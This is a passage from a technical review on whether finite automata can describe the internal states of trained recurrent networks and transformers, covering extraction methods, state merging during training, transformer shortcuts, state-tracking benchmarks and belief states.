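- Labels for the states. A researcher who knows the correct DFA can label every hidden state with the state the DFA would be in, then search the activations for those labels. The search can't find a distinction that the correct DFA doesn't make.

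Researchers who compare hidden states directly must also decide how close two of them have to be to count as one. For the even-1s task, van Rossem and Saxe set this limit at 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden states. When they counted a transformer's states in a side experiment, a much larger or smaller limit gave either a single state or the maximum possible number at every stage of training. A count that depends so heavily on the limit can't by itself show how many states a network has.

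Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who plans to discard the network. But he argued that extraction can mislead anyone who wants to understand the network, because the finite-state description it produces may be an illusion.

### Kolen's two objections

Kolen points out that the equivalence of two states depends on their future outputs, whereas a grid or a clustering algorithm groups hidden states by how close they are now. His first objection is that states that are close now may not stay close.

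One of his examples is a number between 0 and 1 that doubles at every step and loses its whole-number part, so that 0.4 becomes 0.8 and 0.8 becomes 0.6. An observer sees only whether the number is in the lowest third (A), the middle third (B) or the highest third (C). Both 0.1 and 0.2 are in A, but 0.1 moves to 0.2, which is still in A, while 0.2 moves to 0.4, which is in B. Similarly, B can lead to C or A, and C can lead to B or C. The system is deterministic, but the observer's record looks as if it came from a machine with random transitions.

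A finer division only postpones the problem. Two numbers that are 0.001 apart are 0.256 apart after eight steps. If they start a thousand times closer, they reach that distance only ten steps later.

Kolen shows the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden values, which outputs A when the first value is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. At the seventh step, some points produced A and others B for the first time. By the fiftieth, the points had spread over the whole set of states the network settles into. A researcher who had treated the ball as one state would therefore see it lead to many different futures. Kolen adds that it is very difficult, and probably intractable, to distinguish a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

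The example proves that such networks exist, but Kolen constructed this one rather than training it on a language. Divergence also matters only if it affects later outputs. If the second coordinate of the invented network varied chaotically, the hidden states would scatter widely, but the two-state machine would still predict every answer because the first coordinate would still hold the parity.

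Kolen's second objection concerns measurement. He uses the example of a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel. At regular intervals, an observer writes down r if the dot is on the right and l if it is on the left. A wheel that turns once in seven readings might produce rrrrlll over and over. Kolen calls each run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. The two runs in a sentence always differ in length by at most one.

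He then collects the sentences from wheels turning at many different speeds, which form the language of all strings rⁿlⁿ, rⁿlⁿ⁺¹ and rⁿ⁺¹lⁿ, where rⁿ means n r's in a row. Like balanced brackets, this language requires an unlimited count, so no DFA can recognise it. It is context-free, meaning that a machine with a stack for memory can recognise it. If the observer records the same wheels but divides the circle into three regions instead of two, each sentence has three runs of nearly equal length, such as rrrccll. A machine with one stack can't recognise this language, which belongs to the larger class of context-sensitive languages. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines whether a dynamical system counts as equivalent to a finite-state automaton.

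The wheels differ from a trained network in two ways that weaken this conclusion. First, the languages come from a collection of wheels. A single wheel at a fixed speed produces at most three sentences when the observer divides it into two regions and seven when the observer divides it into three, and a DFA can recognise any finite set of sentences. Second, the observer has to invent an output for a wheel, whereas a network trained to accept or reject strings already has one. A researcher can't change which strings the network accepts by dividing its hidden states differently. The objection therefore weakens claims about a network's states more than claims about its language.

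### Testing whether any finite automaton fits

According to Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, Mike Casey showed in 1996 that if a network robustly models a finite-state automaton, the grid method of Giles and colleagues will extract that automaton, provided the grid is fine enough. "Robustly" means, roughly, that small disturbances to the hidden state don't matter. The result does not establish whether a given trained network models an automaton robustly, or how fine the grid has to be.

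Blair and Pollack looked for a way to test the first of these. Their procedure applies the splitting steps of minimisation in rounds, directly to all the hidden states the network can reach. Two hidden states stay in the same group only if no continuation separates them, which is the definition Kolen accused other methods of ignoring.

After each round, the groups form the states of an automaton. A state has several transitions for the same symbol if that symbol leads its members to different groups. Blair and Pollack prove that once every state has only one transition for each symbol, no further splits occur and the automaton matches the network exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the splitting never ends.

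A computer can't carry out the procedure on infinitely many hidden states, so Blair and Pollack moved each hidden state to the nearest point of a lattice. A lattice has finitely many points, so splitting always ends, whether or not the network's language is regular. They therefore ran the procedure on two lattices, one finer than the other. They took the language to be regular if the automaton had the same size on both, and not regular if it grew a great deal on the finer one.

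They trained a network with two hidden values on each of Tomita's seven original sets of training strings. The table gives the size of the largest automaton when each network had just learned its training strings, and the size of the DFA that Tomita had found by exhaustive search:

| Tomita grammar | States, 200 × 200 lattice | States, 500 × 500 lattice | Tomita's DFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
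| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

By this test, five of the seven networks had learned languages that are not regular, although they classified all their training strings correctly. With more training, the networks for grammars 4 and 6 learned regular languages, and the procedure then returned automata with four and three states, respectively, on both lattices. The other three networks' languages were still not regular after 10,000 passes through the data. Blair and Pollack suggest that with few training strings, a language that is not regular can be easier for a network to learn than the small regular language a researcher expects.

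The change could be abrupt. After 371 passes, the automaton extracted from the network for grammar 4 had up to 2,564 states on the finer lattice. After one more pass, it was Tomita's four-state DFA, although the weights had moved a total distance of only 0.004. A difference in weights too small to notice in any other way may therefore determine whether a finite automaton can describe a network exactly.

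The early rounds gave reliable facts about the network even without a final automaton. The network for grammar 2 never became regular, but its second automaton showed that the network rejects every string ending in 1, and the third showed that the network accepts every non-empty repetition of 10.

Blair and Pollack call their results strong empirical evidence, not a formal proof. The network for grammar 5 is a reason for caution, because its automaton shrank from 21 states to seven on the finer lattice. Seven is still more than Tomita's four, so either the network had learned a different language that also fits the training strings, or the finer lattice was still too coarse. The method also can't scale to large networks, since two hidden values need 250,000 lattice points at the finer setting and 100 would need about 10²⁷⁰.

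Jacobsson's view of an extracted automaton as a proxy avoids part of Kolen's criticism, because a proxy only has to yield correct answers to questions about the network and doesn't need to share its states. But this view doesn't settle whether the automaton describes the network's own states. Jacobsson's suspicion that researchers tend to look for the machine that generated their data also applies to much of the later work, which begins with a known DFA.

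### Networks with different states from the expected DFA

The network that Jacobsson mentions, which succeeded without forming the expected clusters, comes from 1991 work by Servan-Schreiber and colleagues. Blair and Pollack's network for grammar 5 shows how this can happen. Its hidden states look like scattered points with no obvious clusters, yet the splitting procedure found seven groups that behave consistently. Hidden states that are far apart can therefore belong to the same group because the network behaves the same way after each of them. A clustering algorithm would miss such groups, and a researcher who relied on it might wrongly conclude that the network had no finite set of states.

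Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Representing Formal Languages*, started with the correct DFA and asked how well a network's hidden states matched it. They generated about 500 random regular languages with minimal DFAs of up to 14 states and, for each language, trained a recurrent network on 1,000 strings. After each symbol, they recorded the network's hidden state and the minimal DFA's state. They trained a probe, which they call a decoder, to predict the DFA's state from the hidden state.

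The probe was not very accurate, and it did worse for larger DFAs. Nonlinear probes did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks did not distinguish all of the DFA's states, so they looked for a coarser version of the DFA. They tried merging each pair of states, kept the merger that raised the probe's accuracy most, and repeated this until only two groups of states remained.

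Merging states always makes the prediction easier because there are fewer states to choose from, so the researchers compared the chosen mergers with random ones. The chosen mergers raised accuracy faster, and merging only a few states was usually enough to reach high accuracy. This comparison controls for the number of groups, but not for structure that an untrained network would also have.

Some of the groups were easy to interpret. In a language of simple email addresses, the program first merged two states that both read a run of the letters a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, where position matters more, it mostly merged states that stand for the same position in the string.

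But no two states of a minimal DFA are equivalent, so a network that really gave two of them the same hidden states would get some strings wrong. For example, a network that could not distinguish letters before the @ from letters after it would have to treat ab and ab@ab alike when .com follows. It would then either accept ab.com, which has no @, or reject ab@ab.com, which is valid. The email network of Weiss and colleagues wrongly accepted addresses without an @. Michalenko and colleagues required their networks to reach only a certain level of accuracy, so a coarser automaton may show what a network failed to learn. It may also reflect a weak probe, since the information could be present in a form that the probe can't decode. The researchers offer evidence against this explanation, reporting that even a very flexible probe never fitted its own training data perfectly.

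With this design, the researcher can find only the distinctions that the labels mark. In the invented network, a probe for E and O would be right every time, so the researcher would conclude that the network has two states and miss its memory of the last symbol, which has no label. A probe with labels from the minimal DFA can therefore show that a network makes fewer distinctions than the DFA, but not that it makes more.

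### State merging

A researcher can look for extra distinctions by starting with too many states and merging them. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis do this in three steps:

1. Run the network on a sample of strings and build a tree with one state for every prefix. Each state carries the network's answer for that prefix and the hidden state after it.
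2. Merge two states if they have the same answer and their hidden states point in nearly the same direction. The merged state keeps the transitions of both.
3. Minimise the result.

The original tree can accept only strings from the sample. Merging its nodes creates loops, so the automaton can accept strings outside the sample. Vahed and Omlin also began with a tree, but they merged its nodes using only the network's outputs, whereas this method uses the hidden states to determine which mergers to allow.

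Merrill and Tsilivis tested the method on networks with 100 hidden values that had learned the Tomita grammars perfectly. Using 300 strings of ten symbols, the method recovered the correct DFA for the first six grammars in all five runs and for the seventh in three of the five. Its automata for the seventh classified 99.6% of test strings correctly on average. The k-means method, with 20 clusters, also recovered the first six but classified only 57% of strings correctly for the seventh.

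The required similarity is again the researcher's choice, and Merrill and Tsilivis show how much it affects the extracted automaton. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two hidden states, which is 1 when the states point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One of their languages consists of repetitions of ab and has a two-state DFA if missing transitions count as rejection. With a required similarity of 0.5, the method merged too many states and the automaton accepted only the empty string. With 0.6, the automaton described the language and was almost minimal. With 0.99, it was correct but had many redundant states, which minimisation then removed.

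Merrill and Tsilivis also offer a reason to prefer the strict setting. The hidden values in these networks lie between −1 and 1. If training pushes them to these limits, only finitely many hidden states remain, and the network becomes a finite automaton. Two such states with 100 entries that differ in a single entry have a cosine of 0.98, so they are never merged if the required cosine is 0.99. Merrill and Tsilivis prove a similar result for networks that have not quite reached the limits, provided that every hidden state is close enough to its limiting version. With 100 entries and a required cosine of 0.99, the distance between the two must be below about 0.03 after each is rescaled to length 1. They chose the setting without measuring this distance, because a strict requirement followed by minimisation worked well enough.

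The states before minimisation are more informative about the network than the final DFA. The networks reached perfect accuracy within one or two passes through the training data, but Merrill and Tsilivis kept training them for about 20 more. For the first six grammars, the number of states before minimisation tended to fall during this extra training, with some sudden jumps upwards. For the sixth grammar, the method needed far fewer strings to find the correct DFA after 20 passes than after two. Accuracy was perfect at both points, so comparing answers on the test strings could not have revealed the change.

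Merrill and Tsilivis interpret the change as a compression of the state space, in which hidden states for equivalent pasts move closer together. They speculate that this may happen because the weights keep growing and push the hidden values towards their limits.

### States that merge during training

Van Rossem and Saxe proposed a mechanism for such mergers in 2025. Suppose two strings require the same outputs whatever input follows them, and the network produces the correct outputs for the first string but not the second. Nearby hidden states give similar outputs, so moving the second string's hidden state towards the first's also moves its output towards the correct one. Merging the two states can therefore be the fastest way to reduce the error, even though training doesn't reward having fewer states.

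They turned this idea into equations for two hidden states that start close together. The model ignores the details of the network and assumes only that it is flexible enough to move each hidden state and adjust each output freely. If D is the distance between the two states at the end of training, then

D² = ½a + √(¼a² + b²).

The number b measures how much the correct outputs differ over the continuations in the training data. It is zero if the two strings are equivalent as far as those data show. The number a is the squared distance at the start minus a term that grows with the number of continuations. The two states merge only if b is zero and a is negative. Some invented values show the possible outcomes:

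| a | b | D² | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 | the states merge |
| −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.16 | different pasts stay apart |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | equivalent pasts stay apart |

The last row explains why a trained network can have redundant states. When the initial weights are small, each step of the network shrinks the distance between hidden states, so the states of longer strings start closer together and merge more easily. The states of short strings may never merge, even if the strings are equivalent. The model also predicts that states merge only with enough training data and small enough initial weights.

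The experiments matched these predictions. As van Rossem and Saxe increased the amount of data or reduced the initial weights, accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect. Mergers occurred only between strings above a certain length. Some equivalent pairs above that length did not merge either, perhaps because their hidden states never came close to each other during training.

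A second version of the model accounts for the tree that appears before the mergers. If training moves one of two hidden states faster than the other, the distance between them can grow before it shrinks. The hidden states of longer strings should move faster because the network applies its recurrent update more often to those strings. As expected, the hidden states of two strings were more likely to move apart first when the strings had very different lengths.

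The main network trained for 1,000 passes through the data. The researchers checked whether the number of states fell simply because all the hidden states moved closer together, but the average distance between them never decreased during training. They saw similar behaviour on random regular languages with up to seven states, and in a network that used a different function to limit its hidden values.

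If two strings share a hidden state, the network must produce the same outputs for both from then on, so a network that makes no errors can merge only equivalent pasts. The finding that all 103,460 merged pairs were equivalent pasts is therefore less informative than the fact that some pairs merged and how few did. The 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, including the empty one, form about 1.05 million equivalent pairs. If the count of merged pairs covers all of these strings, only about one equivalent pair in ten merged.

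The network's success on strings of length 10,000 is also relevant to Kolen's first objection. If a difference of 1% of the standard deviation doubled at every step, it would exceed a full standard deviation after seven steps. This can't have happened in the part of the hidden state that determines parity, or the network would have failed on long strings.

Van Rossem and Saxe's work is some of the best evidence that an extracted automaton can describe a recurrent network's own states. Before minimisation, the automaton contains distinctions that the researchers did not add and the task does not require, and it develops through a mechanism that can be used to make further predictions. But their model covers only pairs of nearby states, and they say that an automaton may describe a network incompletely when the task is more complex or the data are continuous.

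### A claim to a complete causal explanation

Llarena (2024), in the self-published paper *Automata in Space*, makes the much stronger claim that a recurrent network's hidden states are homomorphic to an automaton. This means that a map from hidden states to automaton states preserves the transitions, so reading a symbol and then applying the map gives the same state as applying the map and then reading the symbol. Llarena concludes that such a map makes it possible to give a complete causal explanation of how the network solves the task without needing to know what individual units do.

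The evidence for recurrent networks comes from three tasks: recognising strings with an odd number of 1s, strings with at least one 1, and strings without a 0. Llarena trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with at most three hidden values on all strings up to length 12, and required perfect results on longer ones. Plots show the hidden states each network passes through as it reads 0101. The networks often had more hidden states than the DFA has states, so Llarena grouped the hidden states that give the same answer.

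The smallest DFA for each of these tasks has exactly two states, one accepting and one rejecting, so grouping by answer produces the right groups for any model that is always correct, including a lookup table. The transitions between the groups are then correct too. The map therefore adds nothing to the claim that the network answers correctly.

A language with three states would be a real test, such as the earlier one in which the number of 1s must be a multiple of three. The network should reject both 1 and 11, so grouping by answer puts the hidden states after them together. But after another 1, the network should still reject the first string and accept the second, so the group has no single transition and the map fails. Llarena acknowledges in a footnote that this grouping differs from the usual definition of equivalent states, and leaves the stricter test for future work.

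Llarena's claim that explanations based on automata are inherently causal, because they break a decision into steps, also needs more support. These are the automaton's steps, and a plot of hidden states can't establish that the network takes the same ones. That would require an intervention. Replacing the network's entire memory with the memory from another string would be uninformative, because a recurrent network carries nothing else forward and its later answers would have to follow the other string. A useful test would change only the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold the parity, such as the first coordinate of the invented network.

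The explanation is also incomplete, as Llarena acknowledges. Six short programs listed in the paper give identical answers on the parity task. Some update a two-valued state and others count the 1s, and Llarena leaves it to further research to determine which operations the networks use. Llarena also accepts that a complete theory would have to explain why individual units seem to have specialised roles.

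The paper has a better kind of evidence, but for a weighted automaton trained by gradient descent, as neural networks are. Squaring this automaton's matrix for the symbol 1 gives the identity matrix, apart from rounding, so reading two 1s in a row restores whatever vector came before. This property of the update holds for every string, whereas a plot covers only the hidden states along one path.

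## Do transformer language models hold states that an automaton can describe?

A transformer can give the same answer as a DFA on every string without computing the DFA's states in order, because it can use every earlier symbol at once.

### Three ways to compute a parity

The parity of a string such as 1011 is 0 if the number of 1s is even and 1 if it is odd. A two-state machine finds the parity by reading the string one symbol at a time. Another method splits the string into pairs, finds the parity of each pair and combines the results. A third counts the 1s and takes the remainder after division by 2.

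| Method | Intermediate results | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol by symbol | 1 after "1", 1 after "10", 0 after "101" | 1 |
| In pairs | 1 for "10", 0 for "11" | 1 |
| Counting | three 1s | 1 |

The methods reach the same answer through different intermediate results. The pair method never computes the parity of 101. Its 0 for the last pair means that those two symbols leave the machine's state unchanged, not that the machine is in state 0 after some prefix. The counting method's 3 isn't a state of the two-state machine.

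Working in pairs is possible for every DFA, because each symbol defines a map from states to states. In the even-1s machine, a 0 maps each state to itself and a 1 swaps E and O. Applying two maps in a row gives another map, and the result is the same whichever neighbours are combined first. Each round halves the number of maps, so ten rounds are enough for 1,024 symbols. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* uses this idea to prove that transformers can simulate any finite automaton on strings of length T using a number of layers proportional to log T. The paper calls a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

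Some automata have shortcuts with a fixed number of layers, however long the input is. Parity needs only one layer. Attention adds up the 1s, and the rest of the layer computes the remainder when the sum is divided by 2. For larger automata, the proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which breaks an automaton into simple components, much as a whole number breaks into prime factors. If the automaton is "solvable", its components are counters that wrap around and memory cells that later symbols can overwrite, and one transformer layer can simulate either kind.

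An automaton that tracks the order of five objects through arbitrary rearrangements is not solvable, in the algebraic sense. If a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and reasonable width and precision can simulate this automaton on inputs of every length.

### What transformers can recognise in theory

Real transformers use a function called softmax to spread attention over many positions, and it is hard to analyse. Theorists therefore often study simpler versions. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, survey what two of them can recognise:

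- **Unique hard attention.** Each position reads from one position only, the one with the highest score. These transformers can't recognise the even-1s language, whatever information they receive about positions. If they receive none and each position can see only earlier ones, they recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are the languages that can be built from single symbols by union, concatenation and complement, without unlimited repetition. The strings that never contain three 0s in a row form a star-free language, while the even-1s language is not star-free.
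- **Average hard attention.** Each position reads the average of all positions that tie for the highest score. With information about positions, these transformers can recognise the even-1s language. They can also recognise some languages that have no DFA, such as the strings with more a's than b's.

Softmax transformers can recognise the even-1s language too, but nobody knows exactly which languages they can recognise in general.

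These results concern the best possible weights, which training may never find. Lin and Barcelo give the even-1s language as the standard example, which a softmax transformer can recognise but is extremely hard to train to recognise accurately. Recent work attributes this difficulty to sensitivity. Changing any symbol of a string reverses its parity, while changing one symbol seldom affects whether a's outnumber b's.

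The theorems also depend on how the network does arithmetic. A 2025 proof showed that a certain kind of recurrent network can't recognise even-length strings of a's. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) constructs a network of that kind that can. Both results are correct, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic and the new network relies on rounding.

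### What trained transformers learn

The shortcuts paper tested in 2022 whether training finds shortcuts. The researchers trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to give the state of an automaton after every symbol in random strings of 100 symbols. For each of 19 automata, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. With at most 16 layers for 100 symbols, the networks can't have used a separate layer for each symbol. But training was unstable, and many runs did worse.

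Half of the symbols in the training strings for parity were 1s, and the transformers' accuracy fell as the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from half. The researchers suspected that the networks counted the 1s and had learned from examples which counts are even. A random string of 100 symbols almost never contains eighty 1s, so such a network would have had no training examples with that count. Accuracy did depend on the number of 1s in this way. An LSTM trained on the same task made no such errors, and it also stayed correct on longer strings, where the transformers failed.

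In another task, the automaton tracked a walker moving left and right along a row of squares with a wall at each end. The researchers had proved that a two-layer transformer can solve this by finding the walker's last contact with a wall, since moves before that contact don't affect the walker's current position. In a trained network, they found attention heads that picked out exactly these contacts. They describe this as a preliminary look and do not claim that trained networks generally follow the methods in their proofs.

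The 2026 paper on state tracking gives a more detailed picture of where trained models fail. Its benchmark, StateBench, asks for the final values of several variables after a long list of assignments. The assignments come in four kinds, from easiest to hardest:

| Kind of assignment | Example |
|---|---|
| Set once and never changed | let x = 4 |
| Overwritten with a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 |
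| Changed by reference to itself | x = x + 5 |
| Exchanged with another variable | swap x and y |

The even-1s task belongs to the third kind, since each 1 adds one to a counter that wraps around at two.

The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Transformers learned the two easiest kinds well at the training lengths. Those without position encoding got worse as soon as lists exceeded the training lengths, while those with RoPE, a common encoding, stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Transformers did not fully learn swaps even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent architecture, was perfect at all lengths on the first three kinds. It learned swaps at the training lengths but failed on much longer lists.

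Much larger models have similar trouble. The researchers tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna without special training for the task. All four models did well on the two easiest kinds, but on the other two kinds they fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

StateBench, like the tests of Vafa and colleagues, measures only a model's answers, so it can't show how the model arrives at them. But its results do limit how far the correct automaton can describe these models. That automaton gives the right answer at every length, so it can match the models only up to the length at which they begin to fail.

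### Automata extracted from transformers

Two studies from 2024 adapted the L* method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. The method looks for mistakes in the proposed automaton by dividing up the network's hidden states, so each study needed a substitute for those states.

In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) worked with BERT, a transformer that reads a whole string and classifies it. BERT adds a special symbol to the string, and the final activations at that symbol summarize the string. They trained a recurrent network to give the same answers as BERT and to end each string with a hidden state close to BERT's summary, then applied L* to the recurrent network.

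They did this for 16 regular languages. The automaton agreed with BERT on every test string for eight of them, and its fidelity on the other eight ranged from 69% to 99.6%. Copying the summary as well as the answers helped. On the sixth Tomita grammar, fidelity was 76% with the summary and 51% without it.

BERT failed to learn the even-1s language, classifying only 50.1% of the strings correctly. The recurrent network agreed with BERT on only 49.9% of the strings, yet the automaton extracted from that network agreed with BERT on 99.6%. If all three figures come from the same strings, the automaton can have agreed with the recurrent network on at most 50.3% of them, so it was not a faithful copy of that network. A possible explanation is that BERT classified nearly every string the same way. Half of the strings were in the language, so BERT would then be right about half the time, and an automaton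 with a single state could match it almost perfectly.

For some languages that BERT had learned badly, the automata had about 30 states. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT had memorised particular sequences. But L* adds states whenever the answers to its queries are irregular, and some of the irregularities may have come from the recurrent network rather than from BERT.

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that an automaton extracted in this way matches the states of the intermediate network rather than those of the transformer. They instead extracted Moore machines using the transformer's own activations, taken just before the last step that turns them into an answer. A Moore machine is like a DFA except that each state can output any label.

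Their transformers had one layer and learned seven regular languages from 10,000 strings of 32 symbols each. The researchers trained three networks per language and extracted the correct machine from 19 of the 21. In this experiment, though, they trained the networks to output the correct machine's state after each symbol. Because the training labels already contained the states, recovering them is little evidence of whether a transformer would form them without such labels.

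Once more, the even-1s task is the most revealing. (Adriaensen and Maene used the language with an odd number of 1s, which has the same two states.)

| | Zhang and colleagues | Adriaensen and Maene |
|---|---|---|
| Network | BERT | one-layer transformer |
| Activations used | final summary, copied by a recurrent network | last activations before the answer |
| Network's accuracy | 50% | 46% |
| Fidelity of the automaton | 99.6% | 50% |

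Adriaensen and Maene measured both figures on the last ten positions of 100-symbol strings. Their transformers were correct for only about 17 symbols on average before the first error. L* still returned the correct two-state machine for two of the three networks, because it starts from short strings and stopped when it found no conflict there. These machines were right for the task but described the networks poorly. With BERT, by contrast, an automaton that closely matched the network could not have been right about the task.

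The method was more useful when the researchers trained the networks only on strings that belong to the language. For the language of strings containing only 1s, the networks were wrong at every one of the last ten positions in the test strings, and the extracted automata matched the networks perfectly. These automata had no state for strings that have already broken the rule, because no training string had broken it. The missing state explains the 0% accuracy, which would otherwise look like a complete failure to learn.

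Adriaensen and Maene argue that a transformer must simulate a state if it recognises a regular language, so no intermediate network is necessary. This is true of the result of the computation, since the last activations must contain enough information to give the right answer. But the transformer computes the last activations for both 10 and 101 from the lower layers, rather than computing the second from the first. An arrow from one state to the next in a diagram therefore describes how the answers are related, and may correspond to nothing in the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and call the transitions in their own method a simulation.

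### How a trained transformer tracks order

Researchers have to intervene on the activations to find out what happens between the input symbols and the model's answer. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this with GPT-2 and Pythia models in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Each string was a list of rearrangements of three or five objects, and the model had to give the order of the objects after each rearrangement. The smallest automaton for this task has one state for each possible order, so it needs 6 states for three objects and 120 for five.

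The researchers first worked out what they would observe if the model used different methods. Suppose a model reads eight rearrangements. If it works step by step, each layer adds one more rearrangement to the running result. If it works in pairs, each position holds the combined effect of two rearrangements after one layer, of four after two layers and of all eight after three.

An intervention can distinguish these methods. The researchers change the first rearrangement so that the final order is different, and run the model on the changed string. At one layer, they then overwrite the activations at the first few positions with those from the original string. If this brings back the original answer, the overwritten positions held what the model needed to know about the first rearrangement. The number of positions that they have to overwrite depends on the method:

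| Layers completed | Step by step | In pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

In the trained models, the number grew exponentially with depth, as it does when rearrangements are combined in pairs. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step computation. This is not surprising for long strings, because a string of 100 rearrangements would need about 100 layers at one step per layer, but only seven rounds of pairing. The share of positions at which a probe could read off the correct order also rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer.

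Some models used a variant of the method that starts with parity, which is whether the rearrangements so far amount to an even or an odd number of swaps. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible orders. These models computed it in their early layers, then identified the correct order among the rest by a process that again looked like combining pairs. In models that tracked three objects, the activations for the six orders formed a triangular prism, with the even orders at one end and the odd orders at the other. In models that did not use this variant, a linear probe could not read the parity from the activations, or could do so only at the last layer.

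Chance played a large part in which method a model learned. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the data could end with different methods. The researchers could also influence the choice by first training a model to predict only the parity. Models trained this way went on to use the variant, even when they would otherwise have learned the plain method.

This is direct evidence that an automaton can leave out a model's mechanism. Two models that both answer correctly have the same smallest automaton, with 6 or 120 states, although they compute the answer differently. The mechanism also affects performance on longer strings. Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the training length and then failed quite suddenly, but the models without the parity step generally failed at greater lengths. An automaton extracted from short strings would not show where either kind fails.

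Li and colleagues point out that a model using one of these methods must show the method's patterns, but that a model showing them may be doing something more complicated. The models were also trained specifically on this task, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same methods on ordinary text.

A transformer can compute step by step when it writes down its intermediate results, which is called chain of thought. If it writes the current state after each symbol, it can find the next state from the last one it wrote and the next symbol, as a DFA does. In the 2022 experiments on shortcuts, transformers trained to write out their states, with a bias towards recent positions, stayed correct on longer strings. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that in such models, separate groups of neurons in the late layers correspond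 to separate states. Even in these models, the written text carries the state from one step to the next.

Descriptions of models trained on ordinary text have so far looked less like automata. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from the attention heads of GPT-2 small. A typical rule is that a Canadian city followed later by the word "speaks" makes "English" more likely. Other rules make a word less likely. For example, "Montreal" in the same position makes "English" less likely. About 100 rules of the first type gave a good description of most of the features they studied, but a worse one in higher layers. These rules match patterns anywhere in the preceding text and involve no transitions between states.

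### Belief states

The tasks so far have one correct state after each string. A language model often has to predict text from a source whose state nobody can know for certain. It can then track at most a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden state.

Suppose a hidden Markov model has two states, A and B. It outputs a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and a 0 otherwise. After each symbol, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Both states are equally likely at the start.

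An observer who sees a 1 updates the belief in two steps:

1. Multiply the probability of each state by the probability that it writes a 1. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Dividing by their sum gives 0.8 and 0.2.
2. Allow for a switch. The probability of A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and that of B becomes 0.26.

The probability that the next symbol is also a 1 is then 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644. More 1s continue the process:

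| String so far | Probability of A | Probability of another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| 11 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 111 | 0.862 | 0.717 |

The probability of A rises towards about 0.872 but never reaches it. Each additional 1 therefore gives a new belief and a new prediction, so no two of these strings are equivalent pasts. A deterministic machine that predicted the source perfectly would need infinitely many states, even though the source has only two hidden states.

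A belief state differs from a DFA state because beliefs vary continuously, while a DFA has finitely many states. A researcher could divide the range of beliefs into 20 intervals and get a finite machine whose predictions are roughly right, but the number of intervals would be the researcher's choice.

A weighted automaton can describe the source exactly with two states. Let its vector start at (0.5, 0.5), and let the matrix for the symbol 1 be

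A₁ = [0.72, 0.08; 0.02, 0.18].

The first row is 0.8 × (0.9, 0.1) and the second is 0.2 × (0.1, 0.9). After a single 1, the vector is (0.37, 0.13). Its entries add up to 0.5, the probability of the string so far, and dividing by this sum gives the belief, (0.74, 0.26). So a small automaton may still describe a network that tracks beliefs, but a search restricted to DFAs will not find it.

In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues looked for belief states in transformers trained on sequences from small hidden Markov models. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs can form a fractal. A linear map from the transformer's activations to the triangle reproduced this pattern. The activations also distinguished beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later symbols.

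This supports the claim that the network represents the belief, but a linear map of this kind is only a probe. It doesn't show that the network uses the belief to make its prediction or updates it one symbol at a time. The researchers also knew the hidden Markov model that produced the data. Nobody has such a model for ordinary text, so there is no known pattern to look for.

### Equivalent machines that explain little

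Some theorems guarantee that a transformer has an equivalent automaton. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) proves this for transformers in which one part reads an input and another writes an output. These transformers use softmax attention and floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers work with, but receive no information about token positions.

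Unlike in a DFA, each position in the string has its own state in the equivalent machines. Each position updates its state using the states at other positions, which it counts only up to a fixed limit. The limit comes from rounding. In one of the paper's example small number formats, 9 can't be represented and rounds to 8. Adding 1s one at a time therefore never gets past 8, so a network that adds up its inputs in this format gets the same total for eight 1s as for eighty.

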